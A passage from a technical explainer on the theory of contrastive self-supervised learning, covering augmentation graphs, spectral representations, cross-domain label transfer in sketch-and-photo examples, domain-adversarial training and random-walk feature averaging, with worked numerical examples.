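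Labels chosen at random can miss a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, 100 random labels miss it 37% of the time. Clustering the inputs first and then labelling a few from each cluster is more efficient. *Cluster-aware Semi-supervised Learning* (2023) shows that, if the predicted clusters are good enough, labelling about log r inputs in each of r clusters is sufficient to get at least one label from every class. The total is of order r log r, even when some classes are much rarer than others.

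### Overlapping clouds in many dimensions

HaoChen and colleagues apply the theorem to a case where they can estimate both ε and h. The data come from r Gaussian clouds in d' dimensions, with variance 1/d' in each coordinate. A function that stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor of κ then maps the points into d dimensions. Augmentation adds random noise whose typical length σ is at most of order 1/√d.

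Let d and d' both be 10,000 and let κ be 1. Two random points from the same cloud are about 1.4 apart, but the centres of two clouds need to be only about 0.03 apart, up to a constant factor. A point is therefore almost exactly as far from members of its own cloud as from members of another, and a method that groups points by distance would fail. The noise moves a point by at most about 0.01, so it links only close neighbours. A walk of many such steps can reach every part of a cloud, but it seldom crosses into another, because each cloud has a standard deviation of only 0.01 along the line between two centres.

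HaoChen and colleagues prove that, when k ≥ 2r + 2, ε falls as a power of 1/d and h is at least of order σ/(κ√d). The probe's error is therefore at most of order κ²/σ² divided by a power of d, up to logarithmic factors, so the probe can be accurate even when the noise is far smaller than the clouds. While the noise is weak, h grows at least in proportion to σ, but too much noise would blur the clouds together and raise ε. A realistic dataset of this kind would contain no two points within 0.01 of each other, so the links exist only in the population, and the result again depends on the network.

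### How many labelled and unlabelled examples?

For a network trained on finite data, HaoChen and colleagues add two terms to the error. The first shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows. The number needed depends on the complexity of the network family, and polynomially on k and on the inverse of the gap between the (3k/4)-th and k-th eigenvalues. The second term shrinks as the number n of labelled examples grows, roughly as r·k^{3/2}/√n. According to the theory, pretraining saves labels because this second term doesn't depend on the complexity of the network. The representation is already fixed, and the probe has only k weights per class.

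Taken literally, the second term would still require about 350 million labels to fall to 0.1 with ten classes and 20 coordinates, even ignoring the constant that the theorem doesn't specify. In practice, a few thousand can be enough. In *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, Oberman (2026) froze a ResNet pretrained in the style of SimCLR and fitted probes on CIFAR-10. About 2,000 of the 50,000 labels were enough to match the network's reported accuracy of 90.1%.

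To explain such results, Oberman adapts a 2007 theorem by Johnson and Zhang about classifiers that keep their scores smooth along the edges of a graph. The expected error is at most C/n, where n is the number of labels, plus a term proportional to the edge weight that crosses between classes. Dividing the C/n term by ten takes ten times as many labels, whereas a 1/√n term would need a hundred times as many. The argument relies on stability, meaning that if we remove one label and retrain, the score at that point changes by an amount of order 1/n, because the smoothness requirement keeps it close to its neighbours' scores.

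Oberman checked this on an artificial graph with 6,000 nodes in ten equal classes, and the change did shrink as 1/n. Adding edges between classes raised the squared error of the scores in proportion to the crossing weight, but caused no misclassifications when every node had a label. The crossing term in the bound therefore seems to overstate classification error.

The faster rate requires the graph's components to be of similar size, and it covers only unlabelled inputs already in the dataset. C also grows in proportion to the number of components. Two photographs in a dataset almost never share a view, so the graph may have nearly as many components as photographs. C would then exceed any practical number of labels, and the bound would be vacuous. Something else, such as the features of a pretrained network, has to link the photographs. The CIFAR-10 experiment is inconclusive, because an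 ordinary linear probe did as well as one that used the graph. Oberman's explanation is that pretraining had already done the smoothing.

Two other papers from 2026 study learning from unlabelled data. Waida and Kanamori (2026), in *Is Spectral Self-Supervised Learning a Minimax Optimal Method of Density Ratio Estimation?*, study how fast one can learn the ratio w(x,x')/(w(x)w(x')), which the spectral contrastive loss approximates. For views with D coordinates and a ratio whose smoothness is 2β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), they construct a version of spectral training whose squared error falls as n^{−2β/(2β+D)}, where n is now the number of positive pairs. This rate is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no method has a faster rate in the worst case.

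The rate improves to n^{−4β/(4β+D)} if the pairs come from an augmentation graph with a limited number of non-zero eigenvalues and some further smoothness conditions hold. With β = 5 and D = 10, for example, reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as many pairs, rather than 100 times as many. Waida and Kanamori show that this rate is also close to the best possible, though in a weaker sense. HaoChen and colleagues' earlier bound fell as n^{−1/2}.

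Applying these rates directly to photographs would be a mistake. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and with β = 5, even the faster rate would require more than 10^46 times as many pairs to halve the error. The theorems also assume that the probability density of every pair of views is above some positive minimum, which rules out disconnected groups. They do show that the slow part of pretraining comes from the general difficulty of the problem, not from the spectral loss, and that structure from augmentation makes the problem easier.

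The second paper, *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples* (Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe, 2026), studies the dependence between views of the same image. It compares two ways of using L augmentations. One applies all of them to every image and pools the results. The other splits the images into L batches and applies one augmentation to each batch, which keeps the samples independent. Both aim to find the k directions in a shallow network's features that augmentation changes least.

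Fleissner and colleagues prove that the error bound for pooling is never worse than the bound for splitting. For solarization, which shifts each pixel by an amount that depends on its brightness, the pooling bound is smaller by a factor of about √L. For random masking with about as many masks as coordinates, the factor is about √d. These results compare only upper bounds, but pooling also gave more accurate directions in simulations of masking on handwritten digits. More augmentations are not always better, because masks that together cover the whole image leave no direction unchanged and may destroy information a classifier needs.

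### Which tasks remain learnable?

All of this depends on the task. On the five-view graph, for example, a representation with k = 2 lacks the eigenvector that separates the first image from the second. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how much of a task the representation keeps, for any task with two equally common classes, coded as +1 and −1. Let η(x) be the average label of originals that yield view x. The measure, B, is the squared length of the part of η that lies within the learned coordinates. If the coordinates are the leading eigenvectors, B is the sum of the squared overlaps between η and each of them. B is 1 if a linear probe can reproduce the labels exactly and 0 if the coordinates contain no information about the labels that a linear probe could use.

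B also determines how far a few labels go. Luthra and colleagues consider a classifier that averages the representations of n labelled examples from each class and assigns a new input to the nearer average. If the coordinates have mean zero, are uncorrelated and have equal variance, its expected error is at most

1 − B + (k − B)/n + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2nB).

With B = 0.95 and k = 20, this gives 24% for 100 labels per class and 7% for 1,000. The first term reflects what pretraining has lost, which more labels cannot recover. The second is the error from estimating the averages, and it rises with k. Extra coordinates therefore help only if they capture enough of the task to justify the additional labels they require.

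Luthra and colleagues tested this with several pretrained networks on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. With a moderate number of coordinates, B came close to 1 for the most recoverable attributes, but the average over all 40 was lower. Error fell as B rose and stayed below the bound in every configuration they tried. They also estimated the leading eigenvectors from pairs of views, without labels, and used them to reconstruct B. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the median difference between the reconstructed and directly measured values was less than 0.05. This supports the claim that the graph's spectrum determines which tasks remain learnable, although computing B for a task still requires labels for that task.

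B is an average over the whole population, so it can be high even when the coordinates fail on a small group. If they capture nothing about a task on a group that makes up 3% of inputs, but capture it perfectly on the rest, B is still 0.97. The bound also assumes that the labelled examples come from the same population as the test inputs.

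## How can labels from one domain classify another that has none?

A probe trained only on sketches will classify photographs correctly if the representation separates the classes along the same direction in both domains (kinds of input). Shen and colleagues worked out when this happens, starting with the smallest graph that has two classes and two domains.

### Four nodes

The nodes are a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo, all equally common. Augmentation can turn any of them into any other. A small crop could come from either a clock or a butterfly, and removing the colour makes a photo look more like a sketch.

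Given one view of a positive pair, the other view has the same class and domain with probability p_same, the same class but the other domain with probability p_dom, the same domain but the other class with probability p_cls, and neither in common with probability p_both. These four connectivities add up to 1, and they are the entries of Ā:

| | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo |
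|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | p_same | p_cls | p_dom | p_both |
| Butterfly sketch | p_cls | p_same | p_both | p_dom |
| Clock photo | p_dom | p_both | p_same | p_cls |
| Butterfly photo | p_both | p_dom | p_cls | p_same |

Because the matrix is symmetric in its classes and domains, its eigenvectors don't depend on the four numbers. One eigenvector is constant, and each of the others splits the nodes into a positive side and a negative side, with two nodes on each. The eigenvalue is the probability that the two views in a positive pair fall on the same side, minus the probability that they fall on opposite sides. The last two columns of the table below give the eigenvalues for p_same = 0.6, p_cls = 0.2, p_dom = 0.15 and p_both = 0.05, and then with p_dom and p_both swapped.

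| Direction | Entries, in the order above | Eigenvalue | First case | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | p_same + p_cls + p_dom + p_both | 1 | 1 |
| Domain | 1, 1, −1, −1 | p_same + p_cls − p_dom − p_both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Class | 1, −1, 1, −1 | p_same − p_cls + p_dom − p_both | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mixed | 1, −1, −1, 1 | p_same − p_cls − p_dom + p_both | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the first case, pretraining with k = 3 drops the mixed direction. The spectral contrastive loss scales each remaining direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives these coordinates:

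| | Constant | Domain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 1 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Butterfly sketch | 1 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Clock photo | 1 | −0.77 | 0.71 |
| Butterfly photo | 1 | −0.77 | −0.71 |

The two sketches differ only in the third coordinate, so a probe that penalizes large weights uses only that coordinate to tell them apart. It then classifies both photos correctly. The photos don't have to be near the sketches for this to work. In this example, the clock sketch is farther from the clock photo (1.55) than from the butterfly sketch (1.41).

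In general, the class eigenvalue exceeds the mixed one by 2(p_dom − p_both), and the domain eigenvalue exceeds it by 2(p_cls − p_both). The mixed direction therefore comes last whenever p_dom and p_cls are both larger than p_both. Shen and colleagues trace this condition back to single augmentations. If q_same, q_dom, q_cls and q_both are the corresponding probabilities for one augmentation of one original, then

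p_dom − p_both = 2(q_same − q_cls)(q_dom − q_both).

So p_dom exceeds p_both if an augmentation is more likely to keep an image's class and domain than to change only its class, and more likely to change only its domain than to change both. p_both is above zero even if no single augmentation changes both, because one view's augmentation may change the class while the other's changes the domain.

The number of coordinates matters too. With k = 2, pretraining keeps only the constant and domain directions, and the probe can't even tell the sketches apart. With k = 4, it also keeps the mixed direction, which separates the two sketches just as the class direction does but gives the opposite answer on photos. A lightly penalized probe then relies on both, and each photo's score is

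(0.5 − 0.3)/(0.5 + 0.3) = 1/4

of the score of the sketch in its class. The photos are still on the correct side, but closer to the boundary. If a developer first rescaled all four coordinates to equal variance, the two directions would cancel on photos, and both photos would score zero. The same probes remain available after rescaling, but training picks a different one.

### When every photo gets the wrong label

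In the swapped case, p_dom is 0.05 and p_both is 0.15, so pretraining with k = 3 keeps the mixed direction and drops the class direction. The clock sketch and the butterfly photo both have a third coordinate of 0.71, and the other two nodes have −0.71. A probe trained on the sketches classifies every sketch correctly but every photo incorrectly.

This could happen if, for instance, clock sketches and butterfly photos had plain backgrounds while butterfly sketches and clock photos had busy ones. Crops of the background would connect the wrong groups, and the mixed direction would represent background type. Background predicts class perfectly among sketches, so the problem would not show up in source accuracy. The sketches have identical coordinates in the two cases.

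More unlabelled data would not help either. The swapped graph is the original graph with the names of the two photos exchanged. Since the photos have no labels, no method that uses only the graph and the sketch labels can be right in both cases. The assumption that p_dom exceeds p_both has to come from knowledge about the images and augmentations, or from a few labelled photos.

### Many inputs and many classes

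Shen and colleagues extend the example to r classes with n sketches and n photos in each class. They draw the graph from a stochastic block model, which joins each pair of inputs independently with a probability that depends only on their groups. The same four symbols now stand for these edge probabilities, which needn't add up to 1.

The average graph again has a constant direction and a domain direction, along with r − 1 directions that separate the classes and r − 1 mixed ones. Keeping everything except the mixed directions takes r + 1 coordinates. The theorem assumes that p_same is larger than p_dom and p_cls, and that both of these are larger than p_both. Let Δ be the smaller of p_dom − p_both and p_cls − p_both, and let η be the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights. If k = r + 1, n is at least of order r/Δ², and η is between 0 and (p_dom − p_both)/(8r·p_same), then with probability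 at least 0.999 the target error is at most of order

poly(r)/(η⁴Δ²n),

where poly(r) is some polynomial in r. The probe trains on labels for all the sketches and none of the photos.

The proof compares the random graph with its average. In the average adjacency matrix, the gap between the smallest eigenvalue that pretraining keeps and the largest one it drops is n times the smaller of r(p_cls − p_both) and 2(p_dom − p_both). Random variation in the edges changes the matrix by order √(rn) in spectral norm. The gap grows faster with n than this variation does, so with enough inputs the leading eigenvectors span nearly the same space as those of the average graph.

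With ten classes and the same edge probabilities as before (0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05), Δ is 0.1 and r/Δ² is 1,000. The error bound is far more demanding. Because η can be at most about 0.002 here and the bound contains η⁴, n would have to exceed five trillion to bring the bound below 1, even ignoring the polynomial and the unspecified constant.

Shen and colleagues also prove a version for m domains, only one of which has labels. This version needs r + m − 1 coordinates, because each extra domain adds one direction. A developer could therefore pretrain once on sketches, photos, paintings and clip art, and use labels from whichever domain has them.

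A companion result shows that some linear classifier on the representation can tell sketches from photos, with an error that also shrinks as 1/n. Class and domain play the same role in the block model, so the proof applies the first theorem with the two exchanged. The theorem then guarantees that a sketch-versus-photo classifier trained only on clocks also works on butterflies.

### The older aim of domain invariance

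Many earlier methods tried to remove exactly this domain information. Their usual justification is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, state in this form, leaving out sampling error:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ*.

The divergence measures how well classifiers of a given kind can distinguish the domains, and λ* is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any one classifier can achieve. Source error and divergence can be estimated without target labels, so the natural strategy is to make both small. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) does this by adding a second classifier, trained to predict the domain from the representation. The domain classifier's gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns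 to make the domains harder to tell apart while learning to classify the source.

The weak point is λ*, which can rise as the encoder aligns the domains. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and belong to class 1 if they are above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and belong to class 1 if they are below 3/2. The rule "class 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is right on both domains. Suppose an encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned, but class 1 is now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any classifier's answer at a given point is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*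 (2019) gives another example in which the training objective is minimized but the target error is arbitrarily bad.

Alignment also forces errors when class proportions differ between the domains. Suppose half of the sketches but 90% of the photos show clocks. If the representations have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must label the same fraction of sketches and photos "clock", so its error rates on the two must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind.

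In the four-node example, the source error and λ* are both zero, but the domain coordinate separates sketches from photos perfectly, so the divergence is at its maximum. The bound is then useless, even though every photo gets the right label. Low divergence is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer. Following the same reasoning, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) bases its method on connections between members of the same class in different domains.

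The classifier transfers because going from sketch to photo moves both classes by the same amount in the same direction. A bound in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, 2025) leads to a similar conclusion through a different analysis, which uses a classifier built from class averages. In this bound, the penalty for a shift between pretraining and later use depends on how differently the shift moves the classes, so a shift that moves them all in the same way adds no penalty.

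In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) assume that probes transfer to unseen combinations of concepts and work out what the representation must then look like. For concepts with two values each, they prove that the representation of every combination must be a sum of one part per concept, and that the shifts produced by changing different concepts must be at right angles to each other. The three coordinates above have this form, and the mixed direction would break it. The theorem doesn't quite cover the four-node example, because with two concepts it assumes that probes trained on any permitted three of the four combinations transfer and give the same predicted probabilities. In the example, the labels cover only two combinations, both of them sketches. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three widely used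 families of image models, the researchers found this structure only in part, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

Shen and colleagues looked for the same separation in a network trained with SwAV, a contrastive method, by fitting linear classifiers for class and for domain and comparing their weights. The cosine similarity between class and domain weights was below 0.02 on average, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) repeated the test on medical data and also found class and domain classifiers nearly at right angles. This is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. It is more informative to compare class weights fitted on the source with class weights fitted on the target, which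 would be identical in the four-node model. Their similarity was 0.40 on one benchmark and 0.19 on the other, which is well above chance but far below 1, so real classes keep their direction only roughly when the domain changes.

Domains are also easy to identify from the features of newer self-supervised models. Deixelberger and Steinberger (2026), in *The Domain Is a Residue*, trained a simple classifier on features from DINOv2, an image model, to tell street scenes in fog, rain or snow from scenes in clear weather. It made no errors on held-out images, although season may explain some of the difference, since the foggy scenes had bare trees and the clear ones had summer foliage. Their method made a scene look clear by changing the features by only 13–14% of their length. A domain can therefore be easy to recognize even when it accounts for a small part of the representation.

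### How supervised and adversarial training can miss a third of the target

Shen and colleagues also construct a case in which contrastive pretraining classifies the whole target correctly but two other methods can fail. It has eight inputs, which we can picture as four pairs in a ring, each with a clock and a butterfly. The first pair are labeled sketches. The other three pairs are photos, and the third pair is opposite the sketches.

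Suppose an augmentation leaves an input unchanged with probability 0.4 and turns it into the other member of its pair with probability 0.06. For each neighbouring pair, it turns the input into the same-class member with probability 0.25 and into the other-class member with probability 0.02. It never turns a sketch into a member of the third pair.

Ordinary supervised training uses augmented sketches and their labels, and these sketches include the second and fourth pairs. The clock in the second pair comes from the clock sketch far more often than from the butterfly sketch, so the classifier learns the right label for it. The third pair never appears in training, so a classifier that swaps its two labels has the same loss as one that gets them right. The swap misclassifies two of the six photos, an error rate of 1/3.

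Domain-adversarial training also uses the photos, but it can lead to the same mistake. The encoder could send the third pair's butterfly and all the other clocks to one point, and the third pair's clock and all the other butterflies to another. Exactly a quarter of the views at each point would then come from sketches. The domain classifier's best prediction would be "25% sketch" for every view, so the encoder would have hidden the domain as well as any encoder could. The swap also wouldn't affect the source loss.

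Contrastive pretraining uses the edges among the photos, which connect the clock in the third pair mainly to the other clocks. With these probabilities, the class direction has an eigenvalue of 0.64, and the next largest eigenvalue is 0.21. At k = 3, pretraining keeps the constant direction, the class direction and a third direction with the same value for both members of each pair. Neither the constant direction nor the third can separate the sketches, so the probe relies on the class direction and labels all six photos correctly. The same holds for other probabilities within Shen and colleagues' assumptions, as long as the probability of producing a given same-class neighbour is greater than the sum of the probabilities of producing the other member of the pair and a given other-class neighbour.

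The result shows only that supervised and adversarial training can fail. Other classifiers with equally low losses label every photo correctly, and a real network may well learn one of those. On some benchmark datasets, the best adversarial method performed about as well as contrastive pretraining. Still, neither objective rules out the swap in this construction, while contrastive pretraining followed by a penalized probe does.

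### What the symmetry assumes

The block model uses the same four numbers for every class, so a clock is as closely connected to a butterfly as a moth is. The connection between sketches and photos is also equally strong for each class. All classes are equally common in both domains, so the theorem doesn't cover the case of 50% and 90% clocks either. These assumptions make the class directions take exactly the same values on sketches and photos, which is why the source probe transfers so well.

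In the model, all members of a group are also interchangeable, so no unusual butterfly photo connects to the rest only through a chain of other images. The model's graph is also much denser than a real augmentation graph. For the theorem to apply, p_dom must be at least of order √(r/n), so each photo must have direct edges to at least about √(rn) sketches of its own class. With ten classes and a million inputs per group, that is about 3,000 sketches, up to a constant factor.

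Some unevenness is tolerable. In the ring, the third pair has weaker connections to the sketches than the second and fourth pairs do, and its photos still get the right labels. But the ring also has a symmetry that makes its eigenvectors easy to write down. Shen and colleagues call their setup highly stylized, and HaoChen and colleagues argued in 2022 that real graphs probably lack the symmetry it requires. HaoChen and colleagues' theorem needs neither that symmetry nor p_cls to exceed p_both. The four-node graph suggests why the second condition may be unnecessary. With p_same = 0.6, p_dom = 0.2, p_both = 0.15 and p_cls = 0.05, pretraining with k = 3 drops the domain direction and keeps the mixed one. The class eigenvalue (0.6) is still larger than the mixed eigenvalue (0.5), so a lightly penalized probe gives both photos the right label. The photos' scores are only an eleventh as large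 as those of the sketches, so a small disturbance could reverse them.

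## How weak can the connection between labelled and unlabelled groups be?

In 2022, HaoChen and colleagues assumed only that some shares of edge weight are larger than others, rather than assuming the block model's symmetry. Under their assumptions, the link between the labelled and unlabelled members of a class can be well below 1% of the edge weight, as long as the links to the wrong labelled classes are several times weaker than that.

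### Three shares of edge weight

In their example, the labelled source consists of Brittany dogs and Persian cats, and the unlabelled target consists of bulldogs and tabby cats. Each breed forms a cluster in the augmentation graph. Three numbers describe how the clusters hold together:

- a is the largest share of its edge weight that any single view sends outside its own cluster.
- g, which no longer stands for a classifier, is the conductance inside a cluster. Any part of a cluster that holds at most half of its weight sends at least a share g of its edge weight to the rest of the cluster.
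- s is the smallest share of its edge weight that any target view sends to the source cluster of its own class, for example from a bulldog to the Brittanys.

The theory is meant for graphs in which a is small and g is much larger than a. The key condition is that s must be several times as large as both a² and the share that any target view sends to a wrong source class. A factor of 8 is enough for the proof in both cases.

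The second part is easy to satisfy because squaring a small number makes it much smaller. If a is 1%, then 8a² is 0.08%, so it would be enough for a Brittany to be the other view in one of every thousand positive pairs that contain a given bulldog view, as long as Persians appeared at most an eighth as often. The bulldog could still be connected much more strongly to the tabbies than to the Brittanys.

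The 2021 theorem doesn't show whether labels transfer in this case. It guarantees that a linear classifier can tell the four breeds apart, but that could be true even if pretraining had placed them arbitrarily, with the bulldogs on the cats' side of the line separating Brittanys from Persians. Edges inside the clusters determine the largest eigenvalues, and the links from bulldogs to Brittanys and from bulldogs to Persians are both tiny compared with those edges. A proof of transfer has to compare these two links, which the earlier proof could neglect.

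### What label propagation needs instead

An earlier theory requires a stronger link. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) starts from a teacher, a classifier that has some skill on the source but may be wrong on the entire target. Among classifiers whose predictions seldom change when an input is slightly altered, the method picks the one that agrees best with the teacher on the source.

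The theory divides the data into groups, each with a source part and a target part. It assumes that any subset of up to half of a group has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as itself, with c above 1, so that labels can spread from one part to the other. It also assumes that the true labels change under small alterations for at most a share μ of inputs. The target error is then at most

max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8qμ/δ,

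where q is the largest ratio of a group's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, and δ is the margin by which the teacher favours the true class over any other in each source group. With c = 1.5, q = 1, δ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1%, the bound is 8%. As μ approaches zero, so does the bound, whatever the teacher's own error rate, so the student can end up more accurate than its teacher.

According to HaoChen and colleagues, this theory requires the same class in different domains to be more closely connected than different classes in the same domain. Cai and colleagues don't state their assumptions in that form, but a graph with four equally common groups (dog photos, cat photos, dog sketches and cat sketches) shows where the requirement comes from. The two views in a positive pair have the same class and domain with probability 0.9, differ only in domain with probability 0.06, differ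 only in class with probability 0.035, and differ in both with probability 0.005.

Suppose the photos have labels and the task is to tell dogs from cats. A classifier's inconsistency is the share of positive pairs in which it gives the two views different labels. A classifier that gives every image its true label has an inconsistency of 0.035 + 0.005, or 4%. One that gets every photo right but calls every sketch a dog is inconsistent only when exactly one view is a cat photo, which happens in 5% of pairs. Limiting inconsistency to a value between 4% and 5% therefore rules out the second classifier and keeps the first.

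Now suppose the dogs are labelled as photos or sketches, and the task is to classify the cats in the same way. The true labels are inconsistent on 6.5% of pairs (0.06 + 0.005). A classifier that gets every dog right but calls every cat a photo is inconsistent on only 5%. Any limit on inconsistency that allows the true labels also allows this classifier, and the dogs' labels don't rule it out either.

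Yet HaoChen and colleagues, citing experiments by Shen and colleagues, point out that transfer can work in both directions. A requirement that the same-class link across domains be stronger than the cross-class link within a domain can't explain this. If it holds when dog and cat are the classes, it fails when photo and sketch are, because the two links swap roles. The relative condition compares each of them with the link between groups that differ in both class and domain. Here, the same-class link across domains is 12 times as strong as that link, and the cross-class link within a domain is 7 times as strong. The second ratio is just below the factor of 8 in the proof, but the method still classifies every group correctly, as the calculation below shows.

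### Averaging the features of each class

The method is called preconditioned feature averaging, and it replaces the fitted linear probe with a direct calculation. For each class i, it first computes

b_i = E[f(x) if x is in class i, and 0 otherwise],

averaging over labelled source views. This is the mean representation of the class multiplied by the class's share of the source. It then computes the k × k matrix Σ = E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ] from unlabelled views of every kind. A view x goes to the class with the highest score

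f(x)ᵀ Σ^(t−1) b_i,

where t is a whole number that the developer chooses.

With t = 1, Σ^(t−1) is the identity, so the method compares the view with each class average, which is already common practice when labels are scarce. A larger t gives more weight to directions in which the representation varies more. If the coordinates are the eigenvectors, scaled as in the spectral contrastive loss, the average square of coordinate j is 1 − λ_j, so Σ^(t−1) multiplies that coordinate by (1 − λ_j)^(t−1).

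The score has a simple meaning in terms of random walks. As before, let F be the matrix whose row for view x is √w(x)·f(x), so that Σ = FᵀF and FFᵀ approximates Ā. Let u_i be a list with the entry √w(x) for each view x in source class i and 0 for every other view. Then Fᵀu_i is the sum of w(x)f(x) over the class, which equals b_i multiplied by the total weight W of the source. Therefore

W √w(x) f(x)ᵀ Σ^(t−1) b_i = [F(FᵀF)^(t−1)Fᵀu_i]_x = [(FFᵀ)^t u_i]_x ≈ [Ā^t u_i]_x.

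The entry of Ā^t for views x and x' is √(w(x)/w(x')) times the probability that a walk from x is at x' after t steps. Multiplying by u_i cancels √w(x') and adds up these probabilities over the class, so

f(x)ᵀ Σ^(t−1) b_i ≈ (1/W) × P(a walk from x is in source class i after t steps).

W is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which score is highest. The classifier therefore picks the labelled class that a random walk from the input is most likely to be in after t steps, and it does this without building the graph. Labels enter the formula only through b_i, so they can also come from a weak supervisor.

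### Why take more than one step?

With k coordinates, FFᵀ only approximates Ā. The largest eigenvalue it leaves out is 1 − λ_{k+1}, which may be close to 1 in a realistic graph. HaoChen and colleagues give 1/3 as an example of a realistic λ_{k+1}, so the largest missing eigenvalue would be 2/3. This is much larger than the links between clusters, but after t steps it shrinks to (2/3)^t, which is about 0.06 for t = 7 and 0.002 for t = 15. The eigenvalues that correspond to connections between whole clusters are close to 1 and shrink much more slowly.

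Taking more steps also lets unlabelled inputs affect the predictions. *Spectrally Transformed Kernel Regression* (2024) considers an ordinary regression based on a matrix of similarities between inputs. If two labelled inputs are similar only to the same unlabelled input, removing it leaves them isolated but doesn't change the regression's predictions. Squaring the similarity matrix connects the two through the unlabelled input, as a two-step walk would. Zhai and colleagues extend this to powers that aren't whole numbers, which turns the walk into a continuous diffusion. For an integer t, preconditioned feature averaging uses a similarity of this kind, but raises only the k leading eigenvalues to the power t and sets the others to zero.

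The approximation assumes that the missing eigenvalues shrink when Ā is multiplied by itself, but an eigenvalue close to −1 would barely shrink. Augmentation alone can't produce negative eigenvalues, but other sources of positive pairs can. The theorems therefore use a lazy walk, which stays where it is with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise moves as usual. Its matrix, ½I + ½Ā, has no negative eigenvalues. The loss L_σ from earlier recovers this matrix's leading eigenvectors with the right scaling when σ = 2.

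### Following a walk across four groups

In the earlier graph of dogs and cats, with labels on the photos, an ordinary walk starts at a dog sketch. Its first step goes to a dog photo with probability 0.06 and to a cat photo with probability 0.005.

The walk can reach a dog photo in two steps by changing only the domain in one step and nothing in the other, with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.108. It can also change only the class in one step and both class and domain in the other, but this adds less than 0.001. To reach a cat photo, the walk can change both class and domain in one step and nothing in the other, with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.009. It can also change the domain in one step and the class in the other, with probability 2 × 0.06 × 0.035 = 0.0042. The total for cat photos is about 0.013, and almost a third of it comes from changing domain and class in separate steps.

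| Steps | At a dog photo | At a cat photo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.013 | 0.095 |
| 7 | 0.238 | 0.073 | 0.165 |
| 30 | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.040 |

The eigenvalues of Ā give the difference for any t. As in the symmetric four-node case, the class direction has the eigenvalue 0.9 − 0.035 + 0.06 − 0.005 = 0.92, and the mixed direction has 0.9 − 0.035 − 0.06 + 0.005 = 0.81. The other two directions contribute equally to both probabilities, so the difference is

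(0.92^t − 0.81^t)/2.

It grows at first because the mixed direction decays faster than the class direction. It peaks near t = 7, then fades as the walk's position depends less on where it started. For the lazy walk, the two eigenvalues are 0.96 and 0.905, and the peak is near t = 15.

The difference never becomes negative, so with exact arithmetic every t would classify the sketches correctly. The same holds for sorting cats into photos and sketches, where the difference is (0.87^t − 0.81^t)/2. A real classifier has to detect the difference against the errors left by the missing eigenvalues, and these errors fade faster than the difference.

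The formula also explains why this method is less sensitive than a fitted probe to the choice of k. In the previous section, a fourth coordinate added the mixed direction and weakened the scores on photos. Here, that direction has 88% of the weight of the class direction at t = 1, but only 41% at t = 7. In the general theorem, adding coordinates never makes the error bound worse.

Too many steps can cause serious classification errors if the classes differ in size. In the long run, the chance that the walk is in a class depends only on how common the class is. If there were more Brittanys than Persians, a classifier with a very large t would classify every tabby as a dog.

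### Where the square of a comes from

Indirect routes like the one through a dog photo or a cat sketch are the reason for both the condition on s and the limit on t. Over t steps, the chance of going directly from a target class to its own source class grows roughly as t × s. To reach a wrong source class indirectly, the walk has to leave a cluster at least twice. Each crossing has a probability of at most a, and there are about t² ways to choose when the two crossings happen, so this chance is at most of order t²a². The direct link therefore wins as long as t is well below s/a². The proof allows up to

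t = s/(8a²).

There has to be room for at least one step, so s must be at least 8a².

The four-group graph doesn't meet this condition. Its a is 0.1, so 8a² is 0.08, but its s is only 0.06. The method still works there because the proof allows for the worst arrangement of edges, and this graph is much more regular.

### How small does the theorem make the error?

The first theorem assumes that the key condition holds and that the target isn't much rarer than the source. For the minimizer of the loss on the whole population, and any t from 1 to s/(8a²), the share of target views that the method misclassifies is at most of order

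(r/(a²λ_{k+1}²)) exp(−tλ_{k+1}/2).

If k is also at least twice the number of clusters, λ_{k+1} is at least of order g². With t at its limit, the bound becomes of order

(r/(a²g⁴)) exp(−C s g²/a²),

where C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. When g isn't small, the error is negligible once s is much larger than a² log(r/a).

The proof contains enough detail to put numbers on this. When the source and the target are equally common, the error is at most

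128 r a² (1 − λ_{k+1}/2)^(2t) / (s²λ_{k+1}²).

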